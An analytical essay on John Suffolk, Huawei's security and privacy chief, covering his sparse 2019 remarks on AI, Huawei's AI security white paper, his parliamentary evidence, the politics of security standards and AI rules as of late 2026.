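# John Suffolk on AI regulation, standards and governance

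## Who is John Suffolk, and how much has he said about AI?

John Suffolk is a British technology executive. He became the British government's chief information officer in 2006, and in October 2011 he took charge of cyber security at Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. His title later became Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer, which Huawei shortens to GSPO. Most of his public record comes from years of answering governments that distrusted Huawei's network equipment.

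Suffolk has said very little about artificial intelligence. The known record consists of one interview, one conference talk that survives in paraphrase, one keynote with no known text, and a passing remark to members of parliament. All of it appears to date from 2019. Anyone who wants his view on governing AI has to infer it from these sources and from his much longer record on the security of ordinary telecoms products.

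### From Whitehall to Shenzhen

Suffolk came to government from retail finance. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page lists him as a former director of customer services at Birmingham Midshires and a former operations director and managing director of Britannia Building Society, both British mortgage lenders. He then ran a programme to modernise the criminal justice system before becoming chief information officer, a job that also covered information security. According to a profile by the Global Initiative, he oversaw a budget of £16 billion a year and 50,000 IT professionals.

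GovInsider's interview *Huawei’s Cybersecurity Chief calls for more focus on AI security* is the main source for Suffolk's views on AI. It also credits him with bringing together the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Cabinet Office and the trade department to work out how Britain should deal with new suppliers. That work led to the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where specialists examine the company's products. If this account is right, Suffolk helped to design Britain's scrutiny of Huawei before joining the company.

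Computer Weekly's *Former government CIO John Suffolk joins Huawei as head of cybersecurity* reported that in February 2011 he asked the prime minister, David Cameron, for clearance to take the job, and received it later that year. He had to wait six months after leaving the civil service. For two years he could not do any work relating to the government, including lobbying, and he could not present Huawei's services as officially endorsed. A Cabinet Office spokesman called the number of conditions "unprecedented". ITPro's *Ex-Government CIO becomes Huawei security chief* adds that the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets such moves, had also approved it.

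Suffolk started at Huawei on 1 October 2011. According to Lee's Reuters report, *Huawei hires ex-UK info chief as global cyber security*, he was based at the company's headquarters in Shenzhen and reported directly to Ren Zhengfei, its founder and chief executive. Huawei was then recruiting foreign executives and former officials as it pushed into overseas markets. An analyst quoted in the report thought the company might need to change how outsiders saw it.

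His first task was to build an assurance system, the checks a company uses to satisfy itself and its customers that its products are secure. It covered cloud services, networks, handsets and the supply chain, and privacy came later. A Huawei slide deck describes the fully developed role. The GSPO leads the work on security strategy, puts it into effect across the company, and supports government relations, public relations and major customers. A separate GSPO Office turns the strategy into detailed procedures and audits the results. So talking to officials and journalists was part of Suffolk's job at Huawei, and he made his remarks on AI in that role.

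He has never presented himself as a specialist engineer. When an MP asked about his technical qualifications in June 2019, he said he was not a telecommunications expert but a "secure business expert", according to UK Parliament's transcript. He meant someone who looks across personnel, supply chain and research and works out where to put controls. He said he would call in a cryptographer for a question about cryptography.

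It is unclear whether he still holds the post in 2026. The latest dated evidence is from June 2021, when Huawei (2021) listed him as GSPO among the speakers at an online event on 9 June and Caixin Global's *Huawei Opens Largest Cybersecurity and Transparency Center in China* (2021) gave him the same title two days later. No announcement of his departure or a successor has turned up. The World Economic Forum's *John Suffolk* profile is still online under a 2026 copyright line, but it doesn't settle the question. The entry is undated and seems unmaintained, with the newer title in the heading and the older one in the text.

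### The record on AI

In rough order of date, these are the known occasions.

- 10 June 2019, London: oral evidence to a House of Commons committee, in a verbatim transcript. The chair asked why a British oversight body had twice criticised Huawei's software engineering. In the course of his answer Suffolk named autonomous vehicles, autonomous robots and artificial intelligence as reasons to plan for how threats might change, and not merely to repair old faults. He went no further.
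- 3 October 2019, Singapore: a keynote at GovWare, a cyber security conference. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore International Cyber Week 2019 Overview and Key Highlights* (2019) named him among the speakers, and Huawei's *Can Singapore build secure and fair AI?* advertised a half-hour slot at 10:00, with security and privacy in a time of rapid AI progress as the theme. Both documents predate the talk. They establish that he was due to speak, and no text of what he said has surfaced.
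- Autumn 2019, probably: the GovInsider interview, a mixture of direct quotation and paraphrase. It has no date, but it mentions a white paper on AI security and privacy that Huawei released in September 2019. Suffolk's praise for Singapore in it would fit the same trip.
- 24 October 2019, Tirana: a talk at a side event of the international conference of data protection commissioners. The source is a press release by Huawei (2019), which organised the event jointly with Beijing Normal University. It paraphrases his call for governments to write AI law early and does not quote him.

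Only the first of these comes from a source with no tie to Huawei's publicity, and it has the least detail. GovInsider, a news site for public officials, ran the interview under its own byline, with no sponsor's label in the text. But the site also published the Singapore article just mentioned, which carries the byline "By Huawei", refers to the company as "we" and advertises Suffolk's keynote. The interview ends with an invitation to download Huawei's white paper. This doesn't prove that Huawei paid for the interview, but it suggests a friendly arrangement, and the interviewer doesn't press Suffolk on anything.

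GovInsider attributes the interview's call for prompt regulation to Huawei, not to Suffolk personally. The passage ends with a phrase about preventing "unexpected consequences", which Huawei also used about three weeks after GovWare to summarise Suffolk's talk in Tirana. He was most likely giving the company's position. He may well have believed it too, but his directly quoted remarks about what AI is are better evidence of how he thinks.

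Sean Yang, the director of the GSPO Office, presented the white paper, according to Business Cafe's *Huawei Releases "Thinking Ahead About AI Security and Privacy Protection" White Paper*. There is no known evidence that it is Suffolk's statement.

Suffolk's last known statement on AI dates from October 2019. He spoke in June 2021 at the opening of a centre in Dongguan where outsiders can inspect Huawei products, but the remarks that Money Central reported were about standards and product assessment. His known views on AI therefore predate ChatGPT and the public debate about large general-purpose models that followed it.

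### A component, not a product

Suffolk told GovInsider that AI was "a very broad spectrum", running "from autonomous killing robots to something simple at the other end". He said Huawei did not see AI as "a separate product" and expected to build it into the things it already sold.

His examples were all simple uses of AI. He held up a phone with an AI chip that could recognise what its camera was pointing at, and might then suggest where to buy the object or give information about a landmark. His other examples were about running networks. He said that building AI into the system had cut the time needed to set up a stable 5G network from months to a couple of weeks. Software that watched traffic and powered equipment down in quiet periods could cut electricity bills by up to 20 percent. Software that noticed odd behaviour in the network could cut the time taken to respond to faults and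 attacks by up to 80 percent. He offered no evidence for these figures, and "up to" gives only a maximum, but the examples show what he had in mind when he called AI a "pragmatic operational thing".

In his best-known line from the interview, Suffolk called complexity "the mother of evil". He was talking about technology in general. He argued that as systems grow and connect, officials lose track of what is in their supply chains, infrastructure and apps, and risks build up unnoticed. He said senior people should ask where their greatest risks lie, and security teams should get the basics right, above all installing software fixes promptly (patching). He blamed half of all data breaches on neglect of such basics.

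Suffolk told MPs that Huawei had kept several versions of the same code in use so that customers in poorer countries could keep using equipment 10 or 15 years old. This made commercial sense, but it left the company with what he called "clutter" that made its software harder to maintain.

Suffolk presents AI as a way to cope with complexity, since it sets up and monitors networks that people find hard to manage. But a system that decides when to power down equipment across a national network also makes that network more complex, and someone has to understand how it fails. By his own maxim, it should count as a source of risk as well as a cure. The interview doesn't cover this tension.

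### Why product-security rules would seem to fit

Suffolk constantly relies on a few terms that need defining first. A law is a rule that the state enforces. A technical standard is an agreed written specification for checking a product or process, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A test is the check itself, and it is independent when someone other than the maker or seller carries it out. A certificate is a formal statement by an accredited body that a product or organisation meets a named standard.

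Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, shows how these fit together. The maker of a firewall writes down what protection it is supposed to give. A licensed laboratory examines the firewall against that document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. A government may then pass a law or a purchasing rule that allows only certified firewalls. A certificate covers only what the standard covers, so a certified product can still have a flaw that the standard's writers never thought of. The scheme's annual conference took place at the same Singapore venue, and in the same week, as Suffolk's keynote.

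Suffolk never spells out how this machinery applies to AI, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. If AI is a chip in a phone and a routine in a network controller, then the customer's security requirements, the checks on suppliers, the duty to patch and the outside inspection that govern those products already govern the AI too. On this argument, AI adds complexity, which calls for more of the same discipline but not for a new kind of institution.

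Suffolk's view of connected devices follows a similar spectrum. In an undated interview, IT World Canada's *Huawei security and privacy chief calls for government collaboration*, he said that "you can't put $10 worth of security into $1 device" and that governments and industry should decide which devices matter and spend accordingly. He argued that a hospital's wireless insulin pumps deserve protection as "mini critical infrastructure", while many sensors do not. Applied to AI, this reasoning would mean regulating in proportion to use, with light rules for phone cameras and heavy rules for anything that could kill.

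This approach works rather well for the examples he gave in 2019. An engineer can specify which equipment a power-saving routine may switch off, test whether it stays within that limit, and patch it if it does not. The approach works less well when behaviour comes more from training data than from written code. Two phones could run identical, faultless software and recognise different things because their makers trained them on different pictures, and a reviewer reading the source code would find nothing wrong in either. Huawei's Singapore article discusses training data and the need to explain an AI system's decisions, but mostly while summarising Singapore's own guidance, and none of that discussion comes from Suffolk.

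Suffolk's approach does not work at the far end of his spectrum, because patching cannot settle whether anyone should build an autonomous weapon. His evidence to MPs suggests he would leave that question to lawmakers. When the committee pressed him on sales of Huawei technology that ended up in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where MPs cited mass detention and surveillance, he repeatedly answered that governments decide right and wrong and that Huawei obeys the law wherever it operates. "The law defines the ethics as far as we are concerned," he said. One member, Julian Lewis, told him he was "a moral vacuum", which he denied. The exchange was not about AI, but the same division of labour would apply directly, with the supplier securing the product and the legislature deciding what people may do with it. That relies heavily on the legislature, including in countries where the government is the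 customer.

Suffolk has no known statement on several subjects at the centre of the AI debate in 2026: people losing control of advanced systems, AI that helps to build its successors, testing large models for dangerous abilities before release, and whether developers should slow down. Few interviewers in 2019 were asking telecoms executives about these subjects. He did mention killer robots, but only to mark one end of a scale before talking about phones.

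## What does he want governments and companies to do about AI?

Suffolk wants governments to write AI law early. According to Huawei, he told a meeting of data protection officials in Tirana that technology, especially AI, was rapidly outpacing existing policies and legal frameworks. He said governments should act immediately rather than wait until further development left them no choice, and that the new framework should both "maximize development opportunities" and prevent unexpected consequences.

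In GovInsider's slightly different version, the opportunities belong to "tech players", who can grow if policymakers regulate the use of AI now. A telecoms executive might want this because a company that knows the rules can invest without fearing that a later law will ban its product. Huawei had a recent reason to value predictability. TechCentral reported in June 2019 that an order from President Trump had led Google to restrict Huawei's access to Android.

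Suffolk thought that countries leading in digital innovation were well placed to lead on AI regulation. He named Singapore as a prime candidate to start a discussion about bringing order to cyberspace, a wider subject than AI. Officials who use a technology heavily probably understand it better. But these countries also have the most to gain from a growing AI industry, and others may end up with rules they had no part in writing. Some of his praise may have been politeness to his likely hosts.

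Neither source records which uses of AI he wanted the law to restrict, what duties it should impose, who should enforce it or what the penalties should be. These gaps matter more than usual because he wanted early law. A legislature that acts before harm appears can't list the unexpected consequences, so it has trouble writing narrow prohibitions. It can impose general duties, such as keeping records and naming a responsible person, or regulate the uses it already understands and return to the rest later. Suffolk doesn't choose between these approaches in his known remarks.

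He also overstated the gap a little. Some of the officials in Tirana came from countries that already applied the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which has rules on automated decisions. His department warned in September 2019 that opaque AI systems might break those rules.

### The white paper

That warning comes from Huawei's *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection* (2019). The GSPO Office wrote it with Shield Lab, a security laboratory in Huawei's research arm, so it gives the position of Suffolk's department. Huawei's list of security papers has an earlier one on AI security, from October 2018, and a later one, from September 2024.

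The department gave a more concrete reason for new laws than Suffolk did. A self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and no law clearly settled who was responsible. The department called for codes of conduct, standards and laws specific to AI and its uses. Inside the company, though, it argued against creating new processes for AI risks and based its AI design rules on existing security rules. The two positions are compatible if the law states what companies must achieve and lets them use their ordinary engineering procedures.

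The paper sets seven objectives for governing AI:

- System security and controllability: the system stays robust and stable, adapts to its conditions, and can supply evidence that it is secure.
- Transparency and traceability: people can follow the logic behind a prediction or an automatic action, and records show what the system did.
- Privacy protection: companies handle personal data as the GDPR and other laws require.
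- Fairness: the system avoids bias, and people can challenge its decisions and obtain a remedy.
- Data management: the data is accurate, complete, available and confidential.
- Competence: the provider specifies the skills that running the system takes, and those who build and deploy it have them.
- Deployment objective assurance: the use is lawful, fair and secure, respects privacy, serves its stated purpose and is not a misuse.

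Most of these concern how well a system works. Only deployment objective assurance concerns whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Under it, the department listed fairness and the absence of misuse separately from lawfulness, so a lawful use could still fail the test.

The paper then sorts AI applications into five levels of capability and assigns a safeguard to each, on the view that risk rises with each level. The safeguards accumulate, so a system at the top level needs all five.

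| Capability level | Matching safeguard | One technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Trustworthy, controllable data sharing | Filtering out data that an attacker has planted |
| Description or diagnosis | Model self-protection | Retraining the model on inputs designed to fool it |
| Prediction | Explainable results | Using a simple model whose reasoning people can follow |
| Assisted decision | Traceable system | Digital signatures that show where a model came from |
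| Automated decision or action | Continuous adaptation to changing conditions | Reverting to fixed rules when the system's certainty is low |

This ladder ranks AI by how much it does by itself, not by how much damage a mistake would cause. A phone that adjusts its own camera settings belongs at the top, under automated action. A program that reads scans for signs of cancer could belong three levels lower, under diagnosis, where the scheme doesn't yet require an explanation of results. Yet one of the department's examples of an AI problem is cancer screening, where doctors accepted only about half of the results because they saw no reasoning behind them. The paper doesn't define the levels precisely, so a screening tool might instead count as prediction or as help with a decision. Anyone turning the ladder into law would still have to add a measure of the harm a mistake could cause. Suffolk's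 remark about spending security money on insulin pumps before cheap sensors suggests a similar approach.

### Who answers for a poisoned dose?

The paper's main proposal is a shared responsibility model, which gives each participant in an AI system its own duties. One of the department's examples is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A small amount of malicious data can cause significant errors in the drug doses that AI models recommend for nearly half of patients.

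Suppose a hospital uses such a model to suggest doses to its doctors. Huawei did not work through this example, but the general duties it sets out would be divided as follows.

- The data collector gathers the patient records. It answers for their quality and security and for having the patients' authorisation, so it should have kept the false records out.
- The full-stack provider supplies the chips, the software framework and the ready-made models. This is Huawei's own place in the scheme. It answers for robustness, for built-in defences against attack, and for making its ready-made models explainable and traceable.
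- The application developer turns these parts into a dosing tool. It answers for the choice of algorithm and for adjusting the customised model over time.
- The hospital is the deployer. It answers for whether the tool serves its medical purpose and for controlling risks while the tool is running, so it should notice when recommended doses start to drift.
- The consumer, presumably the patient here, has to use the product as instructed, and can do nothing about the attack.
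- Lawmakers write the rules that make each participant's responsibilities clear.

Since a doctor makes the final choice, the tool counts as an assisted decision. It needs filtered data, a protected model, explainable results and a traceable system, which should help investigators find the planted records. If the model controlled a drug pump directly, it would move to the top level and would also need a fallback, perhaps a conventional dosing table, when its certainty was low. The fallback would offer only limited protection, because a model trained on poisoned data can be confident when it is wrong, and the fallback would not start in those cases.

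The scheme is useful before an accident, because it gives each participant a list of things to do, but much less useful afterwards. Every participant shares the duty of data management, so the collector can blame the provider's filter, the provider can blame the developer's adjustments, and all of them can blame the hospital for not watching. The department conceded that users have difficulty tracing a fault to the participant that caused it, but it left lawmakers to decide how to divide compensation when several have failed. The lawmakers' own place in the scheme is unclear, because the white paper gives them duties but Huawei's launch announcement omits them from its list of five accountable roles.

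Huawei required both Suffolk, as GSPO, and the chief legal officer to approve privacy decisions for high-risk businesses. For example, both had to approve HiAI, the company's AI platform for phones and other devices, before deployment. So Suffolk apparently had a veto over the kind of phone AI that he showed GovInsider. Requiring these approvals is a real control, since it stops a product team from approving its own work. But both officers worked for Huawei, and the paper gives no criteria for what counts as high-risk and no case in which either of them refused.

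The same limit applies to the section on verification, whose motto is "Assume nothing, believe no one, and check everything". The checks are logging what happens to data, collecting user feedback, and gathering evidence that results are explainable and traceable. Huawei carries out all of them on its own products. The certificates the paper describes for Huawei's AI platform certify developers who have trained on its tools, not the tools themselves.

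### What a vendor should judge for itself

Under the shared responsibility model, the deployer mostly decides what the AI is used for. Three months before the white paper appeared, MPs questioning Suffolk about surveillance and network equipment, not AI, had asked him what happens when the deployer is a repressive state.

The exchange takes up much of his session on 10 June 2019, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). The chair, Norman Lamb, began with "safe city" projects, which Suffolk described as a loose label for anything from traffic lights to CCTV. Lamb then cited a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which alleged that Huawei supplied and assisted the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang. Suffolk answered that Huawei's contracts there were with third parties. Typically it provided data centres or storage, which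 the third party built into a package for its own customer. Darren Jones, another member, asked whether Huawei had any control over how that third party dealt with the Chinese state, and Suffolk replied, "Not that I am aware of, no."

In the white paper's terms, Huawei would be the provider, the third party something like the application developer, and the police the deployer. A surveillance system that was secure, accurate and well documented could meet all of the provider's duties. If the government that the police work for also writes the law, nobody in the chain has both a duty and a reason to object.

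Suffolk maintained that governments decide what is right and wrong, which he called "their sovereign duty". He said the company condemned human rights abuses wherever they occurred, but he would not say whether any had occurred in this case. When asked if there was any regime he would refuse to work for, he said he had never thought about it.

He did leave some judgments to the vendor. When Jones asked whether Huawei had ever turned down a customer, Suffolk said, "I don't think we do it on customers; we do it on products", explaining that the company stayed in commercial products. He couldn't say whether it had ever refused a sale, because he didn't work in sales. He also accepted that most laws don't forbid backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, and said Huawei would look at a request for one from a security point of view. If any country put the company under pressure that it "felt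 was wrong", he said, it would prefer to close the business.

So in Suffolk's view, a vendor may refuse to weaken the security of its equipment, even where no law requires it to refuse, but it should not judge what a customer lawfully does with equipment that works. The promise to close the business is hard to reconcile with this, because a company that makes no moral judgments has no basis for deciding that pressure is wrong. Later in the session Jones asked what an "untoward" government request would be, and Suffolk defined it as a request to break the law. On that definition, the promise would not protect anyone from a government that had legalised what it wanted.

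MPs objected harshly that obeying the law was not enough. Julian Lewis, who chaired the Defence Committee and had joined the session, said that Nazi Germany had plenty of law too. He asked how Suffolk would feel if Huawei equipment helped a future Chinese government to repeat the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Suffolk denied that Huawei was complicit in anything and said it complied with the law. Lewis compared this defence to that of the makers of the gas chambers and added, "And so did they." Graham Stringer asked if the committee could fairly compare Huawei with IG Farben, which he said had supplied Zyklon B to the Nazi government. Suffolk said he didn't know the circumstances. His main reply was that MPs would surely say no if he asked them whether Huawei should ignore the law.

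Suffolk's argument gives a reason for a vendor to obey the law, but not for it to supply everything the law allows. Huawei worked in 170 countries, and few governments would welcome a foreign supplier that overrode their laws whenever its executives disapproved. But the MPs wanted Huawei to obey British law and hadn't asked it to ignore any other. They had asked why it did business it was free to decline, and a company that turns down a contract usually breaks no law.

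Huawei's white paper sets a higher standard than Suffolk did. In it, the company promised never to harm any individual and never to accept a request to use its products for malicious purposes, and it made no exception for lawful requests. If that promise goes beyond obeying the law, someone at Huawei has to judge what counts as harm.

Lamb wrote to the culture secretary in July 2019 that his committee had found no technical grounds for excluding Huawei entirely, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*. But the committee left open a total ban on ethical or geopolitical grounds. BusinessTech's *UK lawmakers call on government to issue Huawei review* (2019) quoted the committee's concern that equipment in western China "could be enabling serious human rights abuses".

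### Huawei's chairman on slowing down

Huawei's most prominent recent statement on AI risk came from Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, on 17 September 2026. Suffolk has no known connection with it. Five days earlier, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for coordinated control and slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it and Elon Musk agreed, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the idea that safety and speed conflict.

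Xu told reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how far their models had come (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*, 2026). He said they might see risks that Chinese developers could not, so Chinese companies might have to move faster until they "could also feel the risks". He added that development and risk management needed to be balanced.

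In English this sounds as if Xu wanted China to build dangerous systems to find out what the danger is. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026) summarizes the session in Chinese, and its version reads differently. In it, Xu says China still has to speed up for now, and that once it can really feel such risks it may come to share the American view. China would see the danger as it speeds up, but that is not the reason to speed up. He also notes that Chinese models are mostly open source, which makes their progress easier for outsiders to follow.

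Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who shares his premise that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because their systems are further ahead. That doesn't show that Chinese labs should accelerate, because they can learn from failures that others report. OpenAI said that same week it would regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. Huawei also profits when Chinese labs build faster, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment for training advanced models, although Xu said it already could not meet demand.

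Suffolk was talking in 2019 about when to legislate and Xu about how fast to build, so their statements don't flatly contradict each other. A country can do both quickly. China, for example, is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents while it presses ahead with deployment. Suffolk never asked anyone to slow down, and he too wanted to protect the opportunities. They differ over how much experience of a risk people need before they act on it. Suffolk wanted rules in place before the consequences were known, while Xu expected Chinese developers to share the American concern only after their own systems had given them reason to.

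## Why does he want common standards, and who should write them?

Between 2012 and 2019, Suffolk explained how governments should write security rules for network equipment. His statements from those years concern networks and products, not AI, and he never set out what an early AI law should contain.

### Judging a product by its origin

Suffolk (2012), in *Cyber Security Perspectives*, Huawei's first white paper on the subject, called it "meaningless" to trust companies or products from one part of the world more than those from another. He noted that Huawei bought 70 percent of its components outside mainland China, and the United States was the largest source, with 32 percent. Huawei's Western competitors had moved much of their work to China, and Chinese partners made over a quarter of Cisco's products. Suffolk concluded that a security policy based solely on a supplier's nationality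 was bound to fail, and he suspected that such policies were really trade protection. Suffolk (2019) made the same point in *John Suffolk's Statement at the Huawei Press Conference on March 7, 2019*, saying that around 30 percent of the components in a typical Huawei product were Huawei's own.

These figures show that a Western label doesn't guarantee a Western product, but the label can still matter. The company named on the box chooses the components, writes much of the software and issues the updates, and at least one government has legal power over that company.

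Two academics who gave evidence just before Suffolk at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's June 2019 hearing give some support to each side. Alf Zugenmaier, a Munich professor who had worked on the 5G security specification, thought governments would do better to set requirements for the quality of security than to judge equipment by where it was shipped from. But he added that some threats to national security are not technological and are outside his expertise. Andrew Martin of Oxford told MPs that whoever designs and builds a system is always better placed to know its exploitable weaknesses. Suffolk conceded in 2013 that American worries about Huawei were "genuine", as Fierce Network reported.

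### Ten governments and one router

If nationality is a poor guide, buyers need a better one, and Suffolk thought existing standards didn't provide it. "The problem with standards today is that they are not standard," he told a conference on cyberspace in Seoul in October 2013, according to TechZone360's *Huawei White Paper on Cyber Security Calls for Common International Standards*. In *Cyber Security Perspectives*, a second white paper that he edited from colleagues' drafts, Suffolk (2013) explained that standards overlapped and varied between regions and industries, and that people didn't always mean the same thing by a standard, a guideline or a best practice. As a stopgap, Huawei promised to publish the 100 security questions customers asked it most often, so that buyers could put them to every vendor.

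Suffolk blamed the lack of common rules on the industry and its customers. "The technology industry doesn't want mandatory global standards," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Register's *The web needs globally backed, verifiable security standards*. In his view, vendors spent money on security only when they had to, and governments and large companies weren't using their purchases to force them to. He proposed that many governments together demand the same standards from all vendors. He expected the whole industry to shift as a result, and private customers to follow.

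To use invented numbers, suppose a router maker has to spend $10 million on redesign and testing to meet a demanding security standard, however many routers it sells. If one government orders 20,000 routers, the standard adds $500 to the cost of each, and the government may well give up. If ten governments order 20,000 each and insist on the same standard, it adds only $50, and a vendor that refuses loses ten customers instead of one. The maker may then find it cheaper to sell the secure router to everyone than to produce two versions, so private companies get it too. Suffolk cared so much about common standards because ten different ones would make the maker pay for ten redesigns, and the extra cost would go back to $500 per router.

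Huawei had a commercial interest in common standards. Suffolk complained that there was "no point in Huawei improving its security on its own" if nobody else did. A company that spends more on security than its rivals has higher costs, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Huawei was already paying for some of this work because it was under more scrutiny than its competitors. But the same reasoning applies to any careful vendor, and Huawei's self-interest doesn't make it wrong.

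Joint purchasing doesn't seem to have caught on. In his interview with IT World Canada, apparently from 2019, Suffolk said only a small proportion of Huawei's customers understood security and put requirements for it in their bidding documents. He took this as a sign that their governments weren't pressing them. By then he thought governments were "going to have to legislate", and he suggested the GDPR as a model because it sets a detailed framework but lets companies use their own judgment within it. He had once sounded warier. Huawei's undated summary of his views, which accompanies a link to its cyber security white paper, includes a warning that too much legislation could limit the usefulness of technology.

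### From the G20 to a European standard

Suffolk made his most ambitious proposal for choosing a common standard in EurActiv's *[Chinese] Telecoms official*, an interview that seems to date from the first half of 2013. He wanted the G20, the group of large economies, to pick areas where a standard was possible and appoint one to three countries to work with the standards bodies without dictating the result. Governments would choose one existing national model as the "champion". Any country could challenge it, but would have to show a clear benefit to replace it.

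The main attraction of this approach is that it gives everyone something to work with while the argument goes on. It also favours whichever country's model becomes champion first, because challengers carry the burden of proof. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a benefit, because no test can settle whether a model that protects privacy better is superior to one that makes it easier for the police to trace criminals.

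By 2019 he was asking for something smaller, a single 5G security standard across Europe that would include Britain whether or not it left the EU. He made the call at a press conference in Shenzhen, reported by Total Telecom. He thought bringing more countries under one standard was better "even if that standard isn't perfect".

1. Governments write the policies, standards and certification schemes, alone or with other governments.
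2. They hold every business to them, including the companies that use the equipment as well as those that sell it.
3. Vendors prove that they comply, and buyers compare them on that evidence.
4. The vendor's country of origin drops out, and buyers can choose the best technology while managing the risks.

An imperfect common standard has advantages over several better ones. Vendors design for it once, buyers can compare products against the same requirements, and governments can correct it later. But if the standard contains a mistake, every certified product may share it.

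The last step is the weakest, because origin stops mattering only if the standard covers everything about origin that worries the buyer, and in 2019 no standard did. Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, had reportedly offered to make the company's equipment meet a "no-spy, no-backdoors" standard. When an MP asked Suffolk at the June hearing what that standard was, he said that no international one existed and that a government wanting such a promise would have to draft its own agreement, preferably tied to the network operators' contracts.

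### Who drafts the standards?

Suffolk wanted governments to write the rules with help from industry. He told IT World Canada that industry could come up with most of the answers and that politicians should then decide. Telecoms standards already work in a similar way. Companies send engineers and proposals to technical committees, and a government may later turn the result into law. According to the 2012 white paper, by the end of 2011 Huawei had joined 130 standards organisations, held more than 180 positions in them and submitted more than 28,000 proposals. Suffolk was therefore speaking for a company that helped to write the standards when he said "Give us a standard, we will achieve it".

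This makes it harder to treat a standard as a neutral test that Huawei simply takes, though it is not improper, since the engineers who build networks know most about them. Suffolk knew the danger and told EurActiv that "whoever controlled the standards controlled the market", although he thought this was becoming less true.

Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin argue in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that who writes standards matters more than ever. Companies whose patents are essential to a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it, and governments can use standards to protect their own industries. One of their examples is WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. In 2003 China planned to require it in every wireless device sold in the country, citing the risk that the American-led alternative would allow foreign surveillance. Foreign governments and companies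 called this a trade barrier, and China backed down, although its government departments and other sensitive institutions still have to use WAPI.

WAPI was a government-backed security standard that applied to every vendor, which on paper is what Suffolk later asked for. Yet its critics thought it favoured Chinese companies. A standard can apply to every vendor and still give an advantage to the side that wrote it.

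American legislators now make a similar accusation against Huawei. In a September 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, accused Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, of the "capture of critical standards organizations". The committee noted that a Futurewei vice president chaired working groups at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and that another employee led work on Ethernet standards. Its main example was "New IP", a Huawei proposal to redesign the internet's basic rules. Futurewei's chief scientist chaired the ITU group where the proposal advanced between 2018 and 2020. The committee believes New IP would have given governments control over the network and made mass surveillance and censorship possible.

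The committee itself says that ITU study groups rejected New IP in 2020. This is evidence of an attempt at influence, but also that the other members could stop it. The committee replies that parts of the proposal have since returned under other names. Invezz's *US lawmakers probe Futurewei Huawei and Nvidia link over espionage fears* (2025) reports that Futurewei did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Futurewei later told the committee that Huawei owned and funded it, but that it generally made its own decisions about operations, staffing and research. It described its focus on open-source work and standards as a way of complying with American export controls.

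The rivalry extends to AI. Zhu (2024), in *China's approach to AI standardisation*, describes a system in which companies do most of the drafting and the state guides them. Huawei joined China's "national AI team" in 2019, and the team had 23 member companies by 2022. These companies open their tools and computing power to smaller firms, which gradually come to depend on them. A company can set a standard this way without a government writing a rule, because the smaller firms have built on its platform.

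The American government also takes sides. Its AI action plan of July 2025 supports international rules that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Zhu and his co-authors think rivals may now prefer no shared standard to one that the other side shaped. Suffolk's preference for an imperfect common standard assumes instead that governments want agreement more than they fear one another.

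Common standards are also harder to agree on for AI than they were for routers. A Chinese national standard for generative AI, which Zhu describes, lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the security risks. The Chinese and US governments are unlikely to agree on what a chatbot may say about Tiananmen Square, even though engineers in both countries can agree on how a router should encrypt traffic. A common AI standard might still cover record-keeping, resistance to attack and accident reporting.

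### AI rules in late 2026

Of the arrangements in place or under discussion, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Suffolk wanted for networks. Many governments agreed on it, and it applies to companies that supply the European market, wherever they are based. But most of the burden it places on companies is still to come. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Suffolk preferred an imperfect standard to none and wanted AI law early, so he would probably have kept the original dates and fixed the problems later. But he also wanted companies to have definite requirements to meet, so the delay is easier to defend on his terms if the detailed specifications aren't ready. Britain is outside the Act, though Suffolk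 wanted it inside a common European standard.

The United States has moved furthest from his model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government can therefore stop a release but hasn't published what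 a model must do to pass. Suffolk had complained to IT World Canada about this attitude among governments, which he summed up as "we're not going to tell you what the standard is".

The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is similar to Suffolk's 2013 suggestion that a leading country take a proposal to the G20. But he wanted that country to work with standards bodies on requirements a product could pass or fail, and the compact so far consists of principles.

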